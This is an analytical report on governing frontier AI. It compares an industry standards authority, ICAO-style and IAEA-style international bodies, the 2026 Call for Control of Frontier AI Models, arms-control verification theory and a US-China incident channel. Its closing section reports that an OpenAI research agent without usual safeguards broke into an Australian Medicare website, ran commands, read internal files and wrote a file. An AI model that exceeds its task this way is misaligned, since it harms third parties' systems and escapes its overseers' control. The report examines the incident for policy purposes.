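The Authority could do much of FINRA's everyday work without a law. It could write standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of companies that comply. Its members could also sign a contract that allowed it to demand documents and impose fines. But a contract would not bind Meta or a Chinese developer that had not signed it, and a member could eventually leave. Members would be most tempted to leave when the rules began to delay an important model, which is when the rules would matter most.

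Anthropic, one of the founders, decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to Fladgate. The arrangement was voluntary, so the institute could not require the test. An industry body without legal powers would be in the same position unless its members had agreed to give up the right to refuse.

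Expulsion is a much weaker penalty without a legal mandate. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading, whereas an AI company that the Authority expelled could keep selling its models. An expelled company would still lose a lot of business if banks, insurers and government departments bought only certified models.

A large developer could also make the Authority's standards partly enforceable by writing them into the safety framework it publishes under California's frontier AI law.

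### Whose interests the rules would serve

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

The companies can reply that few other people know how to test a frontier model, and that a government could take years to build a competent regulator. This is a strong reason to involve them, but a much weaker reason to leave them in charge. FINRA also depends on its industry's money and expertise, which is why its rules have to go through the SEC. Hassabis's original proposal included federal oversight and independent experts on the board. The Authority lacks that oversight, so the independence of its board matters much more, but the companies have not published any rules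 for appointing the board.

Zuckerberg argues that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Some evidence supports this. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards in internal tests. However, OpenAI wrote those standards and could lower them for the next model. A common standard would at least make such a change visible.

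Rival companies could also test each other's models, since each has a reason to find faults in the other's products. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. The agreement would cover only models that are already commercially available, so it could not replace testing before release. Companies that test each other might also be lenient with each other.

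Smaller developers worry that safety rules will keep them out of the market. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier addresses this well for most startups and universities, but it does less for a company that has just built its first frontier model. That company would have to pay for the required safeguards out of much smaller revenues than Google's, and in the early years it would face tests that its larger competitors had helped develop.

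Open models are the hardest case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot withdraw it if a danger appears later. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, but it is also harder to enforce, because a ban on releasing a Chinese model in the United States would not stop Americans from downloading it from elsewhere. Hassabis would give open-source developers a place on the board, which would let them influence the tests but would not solve this problem.

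### An agreement among competitors

Antitrust law restricts what competing companies can agree on. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that frontier laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from competition.

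The companies' legal risk probably depends on what they agree to do, and Hassabis's proposal includes both shared safety tests and a slowdown. Competitors in many industries use common technical standards, and an agreement to run the same safety tests would be relatively easy to defend. An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because it would delay products that customers want and could keep prices high.

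Government supervision would also help with antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the fixed commissions that brokers charged, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. The Authority would have no equivalent of the SEC to approve its decisions, so its founders could not count on the same protection and may need the government's help, even though their plan gives the government no role.

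Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it does not rule out every exemption. Congress could allow the companies to share tests and incident data for a few years and require a federal agency to approve any joint slowdown. Such an exemption would give the companies little opportunity to fix prices or exclude a rival, and would bring back some of the federal supervision that the White House failed to agree on.

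### Whether other countries would accept an American standard

OpenAI has gone further than its partners in calling for American leadership abroad. In May 2026 it supported a US-led global AI body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In September, OpenAI asked Washington to lead a global push for standards for AI systems that improve themselves, Stan reports.

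OpenAI describes what these standards should cover in its policy commitments, where it promises to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk, preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. Under compatible rules, France and Japan, for example, could set different limits on the same model while relying on the same test results. This would save developers from repeating similar tests in every country and would require less of governments than a single global rulebook.

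OpenAI also promises to build a voluntary standard with other laboratories "with or without government support". That may be practical in the United States, but foreign governments are likely to want an American authority that is accountable for the standard. OpenAI itself argues in *Keeping America out in front on AI* that the United States needs a strong national foundation before it can lead internationally. Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that laws in California, New York and Illinois are beginning to provide that foundation. At the federal level, the Accord is a weak substitute because the government cannot enforce it.

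Altman's offer of access to the technology gives other countries a reason to join. A government without its own frontier developers might gladly accept American tests in return for reliable access to the best models. But a country that rejected the rules could lose that access, and the countries that depend most on American models would be least able to object. The offer would matter much less to China, which has its own developers.

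Britain has so far been cooperative. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AISI offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort and says it does not want to impose requirements. It hopes the resulting practices will later inform formal standards. The National reports that the British government has larger ambitions and wants to use its G20 presidency to assemble a regulatory coalition of willing countries.

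Australia, by contrast, plans a binding law, which Piper Alderman summarised. Australia could still adopt American tests, but its own regulator would decide whether a company had complied. Many other governments would probably prefer this because it lets them use American expertise without giving American companies the final say. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

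The Paris Call for AI Security, the declaration Macron promoted at Bridgetown, shows that some companies will accept commitments made jointly with foreign governments. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to permit some independent testing, follow common technical standards and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Neither Google, the third founder of the planned Authority, nor the US government had signed when Canada announced its support. Cohere signed two months after Gomez called the American laboratories a cartel.

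## Proposals for a standards body created by governments

Governments can make laws that developers have to obey, which the companies' planned Standards Authority cannot do. But a body made up of governments would also need a way to hold its own members to the standard. One proposal relies on access to markets for this, and another on the supply of advanced chips. A third, which 22 political leaders signed in September 2026, does not yet include any means of pressure.

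### How ICAO audits a country

The market-access proposal is modelled on civil aviation. Nearly every country belongs to ICAO and applies its minimum standards for pilots, aircraft and air traffic control through national law. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, requires a country to notify ICAO if it departs from a standard. Members also accept one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if these meet the minimum standards.

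This works only if countries can trust foreign regulators, so ICAO has audited those regulators since 1999. The auditors examine governments, not airlines. Among other things, they check whether a country has an adequate aviation law, enough qualified inspectors and a working procedure for fixing the faults those inspectors find.

In early 2015 an ICAO audit found that Thailand was not vetting its airlines properly before licensing them. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and in June ICAO published a warning. In December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand reformed its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. ICAO did not ban any flights itself, but its audit gave other governments a reason to use powers they already had.

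### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards, and each member would pass them into law and supervise its own developers. The IAIO would certify countries whose rules and regulators were good enough. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The plan excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

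Certifying countries helps to protect commercial secrets. A government may not want foreign inspectors in the offices of its frontier developers, and under this plan only its own regulator would deal with those companies. Trager and colleagues expect this to reduce the risk that the technology spreads to rivals, and to allow a faster response when a company breaks the rules. Countries that could not afford to monitor their own companies could ask the IAIO to do it.

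The plan also changes who has to act when a member cheats. Governments normally have to agree on sanctions, and each would prefer that others bear the cost. Under one version of the plan, the IAIO would eventually certify only countries that had written the import ban into their own laws. If it then withdrew a country's certificate, the bans would apply in every member state without a new decision, and the offender's allies would have to organise to block them. However, a parliament that has passed a ban can repeal it, and might well do so if the offender were an important trading partner.

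Customs officers would probably also struggle to enforce a ban on such a wide range of goods. An aircraft carries a registration mark and has to land, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a car which AI model helped write its software. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services, because the buyer usually knows where the seller is based.

A more serious worry is that a respected regulator may be too lenient with its country's most important company. The US Federal Aviation Administration had an excellent reputation when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Other countries largely relied on its approval. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An audit of the whole American system would probably not have found the fault in one aircraft, and an IAIO audit could miss a dangerous model in the same way.

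Supporters of the plan can reply that certification doesn't take away a country's right to protect itself. China and the European Union both grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. But this right gives less protection against AI, because a country can keep an aircraft out of its airspace much more easily than it can keep out an agent attacking from a server abroad. So the IAIO would probably need to see the test results for the most capable models, even if it left the supervision of companies to national regulators.

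Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process. The organisation's structure would be agreed within six months, and the standards would be developed separately. They also suggested that a small group of states could begin and admit others later. Macron's proposal at Bridgetown would put the same kind of pressure directly on companies.

### An agency that decides who can buy chips

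Chip controls are optional in the IAIO plan, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on them much more heavily. It proposes an International AI Agency (IAIA), modelled on the IAEA, and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT restricts members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Similarly, the IAIA would certify countries that regulated frontier AI adequately, and members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to those countries. A country that failed certification could regain access by correcting the problem.

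National governments would regulate the companies. A company would notify its government before any training run above a compute threshold, which Belfield puts at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Over time, the government could require a risk assessment before training starts, audits of large data centres, and independent tests before release. The IAIA would check that countries were applying these rules. Unlike the IAIO, it would monitor individual companies and data centres, and it might eventually send its own inspectors. Belfield nevertheless regards the two models as points on a spectrum.

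The restriction would cover very few products. By the estimate Belfield uses, the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a country without a certificate could still buy phones and ordinary computers.

Belfield gives several reasons why a government might join. Advanced chips become outdated within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough of them to stay at the frontier. Their production depends on companies in only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the supply chain have a single supplier, whereas the controlled nuclear goods each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Producing countries that regulate their developers would also have a reason to take part, because they would not want to supply a "compute haven" where companies could avoid the rules. Finally,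 the IAIA would have a second job, as the IAEA does. It would promote research and share the benefits of AI, so a country without an AI industry would receive something in return for accepting oversight.

Belfield expects the agency to grow out of existing cooperation. The AI safety institutes would test models and agree on methods, and governments would turn these into safeguards at the regular AI summits. Monitoring would come later, followed by inspections. The institutes have since run several joint tests, but their network has no role in checking compliance. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments said they aimed to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit, in France. The Call that 22 leaders signed more than two years later did not define any thresholds.

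Inspections may take much longer. The IAEA agreed on its model for inspections in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. Belfield takes this as evidence that an agency can start small and gain powers gradually. But thirteen years is a long time in AI, where the architecture behind today's language models did not exist in 2013.

The plan also assumes that the most dangerous abilities will continue to require huge numbers of new chips. Belfield says that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, weakened this link. The link may already be weak for cyberattacks, because an ability that only the largest models have one year can appear in much cheaper models soon afterwards. The best reply is that the agreement would still give defenders time. The first model to cross a threshold will usually be a very large one,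 and defenders could repair their systems before smaller models catch up.

Many governments would also object that the agreement is unfair. The NPT recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons, and a chip agreement could create a similar divide. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent losing access. Some critics see the plan as hostile to China. Belfield replies that existing export controls already cut some countries off, and that the agreement would at least offer them a way to regain access. This is a good answer for countries already under controls, but a much weaker one for countries that can buy chips freely today, since they would take on new duties just to keep the access they have.

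### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN headquarters in New York. The appeal calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. It calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, "enable verification" and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

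The published text of the Call has 22 signatories: Ursula von der Leyen, as president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 20 countries, but DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* gives 22 states, and another count gives 21 countries and the European Union. The Call remains open to other leaders, so later counts may be higher.

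The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the Call's signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's member states, only eight of which signed for themselves. Of the five places that Belfield's chip agreement depends on, only the Netherlands signed at the launch. The United Arab Emirates also signed. Belfield expected it to resent limits on its chips, but the Call doesn't mention chips.

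#### Inside the UN or outside it

Hindustan Times describes the proposed institution as part of the UN framework, but the text says only that UN member states should explore creating it. Stubb told Politico, according to DCNews, that he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to leave other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject, since these groups have a more focused approach. He also compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

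The choice of forum matters because a treaty could give the institution a right to inspect, whereas a General Assembly resolution could not. The G20 could move faster than treaty negotiators or the Assembly, but it has no founding treaty and its declarations are political, not legally binding.

The wording on verification is also cautious. An institution could "enable verification" by accrediting evaluators or collecting their reports, without employing any inspectors. In the Finnish announcement, Stubb went a little further and encouraged UN members to act to create such international bodies, whereas the Call asks them only to explore the idea.

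The duty to convene states is the most original part. The World Health Organization does something similar when its director-general calls an emergency committee about a disease outbreak. The committee's advice does not bind governments, but it helps them assess the same danger at the same time. For AI, the institution would first need to learn that a model had crossed a threshold, and the developer would normally know before anyone else. The Call's request for shared incident reports would not fully solve this problem, because a company can discover a dangerous ability without an incident.

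#### Existing laws as an alternative

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the leaders are focusing on the wrong problem. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that society is losing control of the companies, not the technology. Negotiating a global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. He wants the European Union and the US government to enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking, and to hold developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour.

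Spielkamp is right about the delay, and governments can enforce their own laws without waiting for a treaty. But existing law has gaps that an international institution could help fill. Laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove if an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to attack. Kenya or Moldova would also have trouble enforcing a judgment against a company with no staff or property there. Fines and prison sentences generally come after the harm, whereas the signatories want states to meet when a model becomes dangerous, which may be before it causes harm.

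### A Canadian model crosses a cyber threshold

Suppose a Canadian company trains a model and finds, before release, that the model can break into well-defended systems without human direction. Suppose also that the relevant international body exists, that Canada belongs to it, and that this ability exceeds an agreed threshold.

Under the IAIO plan, the company would deal only with the Canadian regulator. The regulator would apply Canadian law, which would have to meet the international minimum, and could order the company to secure the model and delay its release. The IAIO would judge whether Canada had enforced its own rules, and would not need to visit the company or see the model. If Canada had ignored those rules to help a national champion, the IAIO could withdraw its certificate, and other members would ban imports of Canadian AI and of goods made with it. This penalty would be strong,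 but it would come late and also hurt Canadian firms that had done nothing wrong. Members might hesitate to use it over a single model.

Belfield's system would involve the authorities earlier. The company would have told the Canadian government about the training run before it began, and independent testers might have noticed the new ability during training. The government could then halt the run or refuse permission to release the model. The IAIA would monitor whether the company and Canada had followed the agreed safeguards. If Canada refused to act, the chip-producing countries would stop selling it their most advanced chips. That would make it harder for the company to train its next model, but the company would still have the current one and enough chips to run it. Belfield discusses chips that stop working unless they receive regular approval, which could solve this problem if governments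 agreed to require them.

Under the Call, the institution would convene its member states. Canada could explain what the model can do and which kinds of software are at risk, and other governments could warn their banks and power companies to install updates. This might be very useful because it would give defenders some time to prepare before the model or a similar one became widely available. But the Call does not specify who must report the model, how soon the states must meet or whether the company has to wait for them. It also would not prevent the release if Canada allowed it.

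None of the three systems would contain the model without a competent Canadian regulator. The IAIO and the IAIA would give Canada a reason to have one. The institution proposed in the Call could help Canada coordinate with others. An institution with a stronger mandate could later adopt certification or chip controls, because the signatories have not ruled out either.

### From New York to Bridgetown

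Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and urged member states to explore the proposed institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Over the next two months, international oversight came up in three more settings, none of which produced a binding rule.

On 23 September, Bengio, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. A briefing creates no obligations, but the Council has wider powers than any other UN body. In 2004, its resolution 1540 required every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution, if no permanent member vetoed it, could require every state to regulate frontier training runs, without years of treaty negotiations.

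The Paris Call for AI Security followed in November. It goes further than the September Call because OpenAI and Anthropic accepted commitments themselves, but these are still voluntary. A regulator might treat breaking them as deception of customers, but a government that wanted to rely on them would do better to write them into law or its contracts with the companies.

Unlike the September Call, the framework that Guterres requested at Bridgetown on 23 November has a one-year deadline, but governments could meet it by agreeing on shared principles without creating a new body. The elements under discussion most closely resemble the institution in the September Call and do not include trade bans or chip controls.

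| Text | What it obliges anyone to do now | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO plan | Nothing, as it is an academic proposal | An agreement between states, plus an import ban in each member's law |
| IAIA and Secure Chips Agreement | Nothing, as it is an academic proposal | An agreement that includes the countries that make advanced chips |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nothing, even for the leaders who signed | A treaty, or national laws that adopt its three requests |
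| Security Council briefing | Nothing | A binding Council resolution without a veto |
| Paris Call for AI Security | Voluntary promises by governments and companies | National laws, contracts or conditions for market access |
| Guterres's appeal at Bridgetown | Nothing | A treaty, or national laws based on the framework |

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, before his deadline expires, so it will be up to his successor to press governments for the framework.

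## Why rival states share evidence or withhold it

All the proposals for overseeing frontier AI depend on shared information. The leaders who signed the September Call want governments to share incident reports, and the Panel can assess only what laboratories and researchers disclose. But a report that helps one country protect its hospitals may also show a rival how to attack them. A government will therefore weigh how much it would reveal against what it would get in return.

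### What each kind of evidence gives away

The evidence that states could share ranges from published papers to the models themselves.

| Evidence | What a rival learns | What both sides gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Little that it could not read anyway | A common picture of the risks |
| Evaluation methods | How to get the most out of a model, and which abilities to aim for | Test results they can compare |
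| Evaluation results | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Time to prepare for a new ability |
| Incident reports | Which defences failed and may still be weak | A chance to repair the same fault at home |
| Records of computing use | Where, when and on what scale a country trains models | Some assurance that neither is secretly racing ahead |
| Model weights | Almost everything, since it can run and alter the model | Tests that either side can repeat |

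Rivals already share published research on a large scale. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). China has been American AI safety researchers' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, though most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

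Evaluation methods carry risks that are easy to miss. To find the limits of what a model can do, testers use techniques that also improve its performance. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build this instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress.

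An incident report is most sensitive before the victim fixes the fault it describes. After that, the report is much less useful to attackers but still useful to other defenders. A short delay can therefore make it safe to share widely, as long as the victim receives it immediately.

The order in the table is only a rough guide. A statement that a model failed a test on biological weapons reveals very little, but the test questions might help someone build such a weapon. Countries also differ in how much they would lose by sharing. Several Chinese developers already publish their models' weights, so they would lose almost nothing by sharing them, while an American company with a closed model would be giving away its main product.

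Bucknall and colleagues rank areas of joint research, rather than types of evidence, by the risk that cooperation would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm. They judge that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on ways to verify claims about AI and on shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents, and harder to cooperate on shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

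Protocols are relatively safe to develop together because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research usually confirms something a party has already claimed, so it need not uncover new abilities. But a partner could hide a flaw in the method and later use it to fake compliance. The paper proposes developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws. Shared infrastructure is riskier because the same computers can run safety experiments or train a harmful model. In joint evaluations, partners may need access to each other's models, and a test of cyberattack skills could reveal weaknesses in a country's networks.

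This ranking is a reasoned judgement, and the paper does not measure the risks or weigh them against the benefits. An area can be easy to cooperate on because the stakes are low. The ranking is also specific to rivals. The AI safety institutes of friendly countries began with joint evaluations, which the paper puts in the harder group, presumably because the institutes worried less about what their partners would do with the results.

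### Enough to reassure, too little to expose

Arms control theory explains more exactly why states refuse transparency. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two states rarely agree to limit their weapons when doing so could leave them equally strong and save them a great deal of money. Inspections could catch cheating, so the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is incomplete without a reason why states reject inspections.

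The reason is that an inspector sees more than the thing it came to check. Any agreement has to meet two requirements. Inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, and they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Let D be the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and S the highest chance of detection that is still safe for the inspected state. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

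D ≤ S

The numbers in this example are invented. State B promises not to train models above a certain size, and state A inspects B's data centres. B gains 30 points if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if A catches it. If the chance of detection is p, B gains an average of 30 × (1 − p) − 20 × p points by cheating. This average falls to zero when p is 0.6, so D is 60%.

A gains 12 points from keeping the agreement. But A also learns about B's chips and defences from the inspections, and could gain 15 × p points by breaking the agreement to use that knowledge, where p is the chance that the inspections catch cheating. This exceeds 12 when p is above 0.8, so S is 80%. Inspections that catch cheating between 60% and 80% of the time would suit both states. Now suppose B keeps military computers in the same buildings, so the secrets are worth 24 × p points. S drops to 50%, which is below D (60%),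 and no agreement is possible even though both states would have gained from one.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing left to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

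Frontier AI is a difficult case by these standards. The problem is worse when the restricted item is small, quick to make or easily mistaken for something civilian, and when other secrets are kept nearby. A data centre is large, but a finished model fits on a few disks, and the same building may serve banks and an intelligence agency. The theory also assumes that inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never raise a false alarm. That assumption is doubtful for AI because a large training run for a permitted model could look much like one for a forbidden model.

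One objection is that two rivals must be open to a deal in principle before they worry about how to prove compliance without helping spies, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues. Tension alone does not rule this out, since states have also agreed on arms control in tense times, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out. Vaynman later gave politics a larger role. Her 2026 book argues that a change of leadership or social unrest can open the way to an agreement, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

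Sharing evidence requires less access to a rival state than arms control does, because a state that reports an incident is not trying to prove that it has kept a promise. A country that receives a warning about a software flaw can check it by looking for the flaw in its own systems, but a report that nothing has happened is much harder to believe.

### What seismologists and crash investigators shared

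In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War took part, and the group kept working for twenty years, although negotiations on a complete test ban soon stalled.

The Group of Scientific Experts began with the least revealing data. In its first large trial, in 1984, seismic stations in more than 30 countries exchanged mainly short descriptions of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. In the second trial, in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings on a large scale. A third trial began in 1995 and became the prototype for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified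 it, but its stations already operate and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

Several things made this exchange possible. Countries already recorded earthquakes for civilian reasons, so sharing the data gave away few military secrets. A large explosion also shakes the ground in neighbouring countries, so a government could hide little by withholding its recordings. The scientists could check one another's data against their own. Because the group could not impose limits on anyone, a government could let its experts take part without committing to a ban.

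In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the Americans would be safer if the Soviets used them too.

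Aviation has had a system for sharing evidence about failures since 1951, when ICAO adopted Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built and where its operator is based, and each of them can send representatives. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and the rules restrict the use of cockpit recordings in court, so pilots and manufacturers have less reason to withhold information.

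The United States and China have used this system together. After a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators travelled to China, and their laboratory in Washington helped read the cockpit voice recorder. But three years later China had still not published a final report. Annex 13 gave the Americans access to important evidence but gave no one a way to make China publish its conclusions.

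AI incidents can be harder for other countries to detect than nuclear explosions or airliner crashes. An AI agent can break into a foreign computer without anyone there noticing. Often only the developer will know about the incident, and sometimes the developer will not know either.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at the follow-up in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to the export controls that limit China's access to chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally view any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".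 In November 2024 the two presidents did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. In the same article, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, said American policymakers offered almost no support for formal talks with China on AI governance. But by then, in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments, and officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel. This fits the objection that willingness has to come first, since both governments had become more worried but nobody had found a safer way to share secrets.

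At a meeting with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). On 25 September, after the presidents' summit, the White House announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

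Describing the plan on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). General testing practices belong with the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively easy to share. Specific methods for drawing out a model's hacking skills would be much more sensitive.

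A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly what would trigger a warning, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 4 December 2026, no one had reported that the November exchange had taken place.

The two governments also need information to share through the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, so it might have nothing to share unless a company volunteered information. Triolo adds that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well both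 sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

Scientists have often agreed more easily than their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, Chinese and Western researchers have signed several joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao called for red lines, including one against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Two months later in Geneva, Chinese officials dismissed similar American concerns. At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists proposed joint research on verification, and their proposal helped put the subject on the list that Bucknall and colleagues assessed.

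These meetings can prepare officials for a subject and show that people outside the United States are also concerned about AI. But participants can mostly share only published research and ideas. They cannot hand over a company's test results, and no government has to act on what they sign.

### How news of the Medicare breach reached Canberra

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges documents tabled in parliament into a timeline. The documents show that OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server, where it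 read internal files and wrote a small test file.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the incident's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But news of it spread very slowly.

- 19 June: The agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: By this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
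- 10 September: After another 29 days, OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: Staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirm the vulnerability.
- 19 September: The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach.

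OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a good reason to delay a full report but a poor one to delay a first warning. Aviation authorities send a notice when an aircraft crashes and explain the cause later. Until OpenAI wrote to them, the Australians did not know they had a security hole to close, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

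A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had faced the five-day limit that the EU Code sets for a serious cybersecurity breach, Australia would have heard by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had the incident on record. Shortening that period would have required closer monitoring of agents while they were working. Australia itself was responsible for the last nine days. A government that wants prompt warnings should give companies a contact line that officials will answer at any hour.

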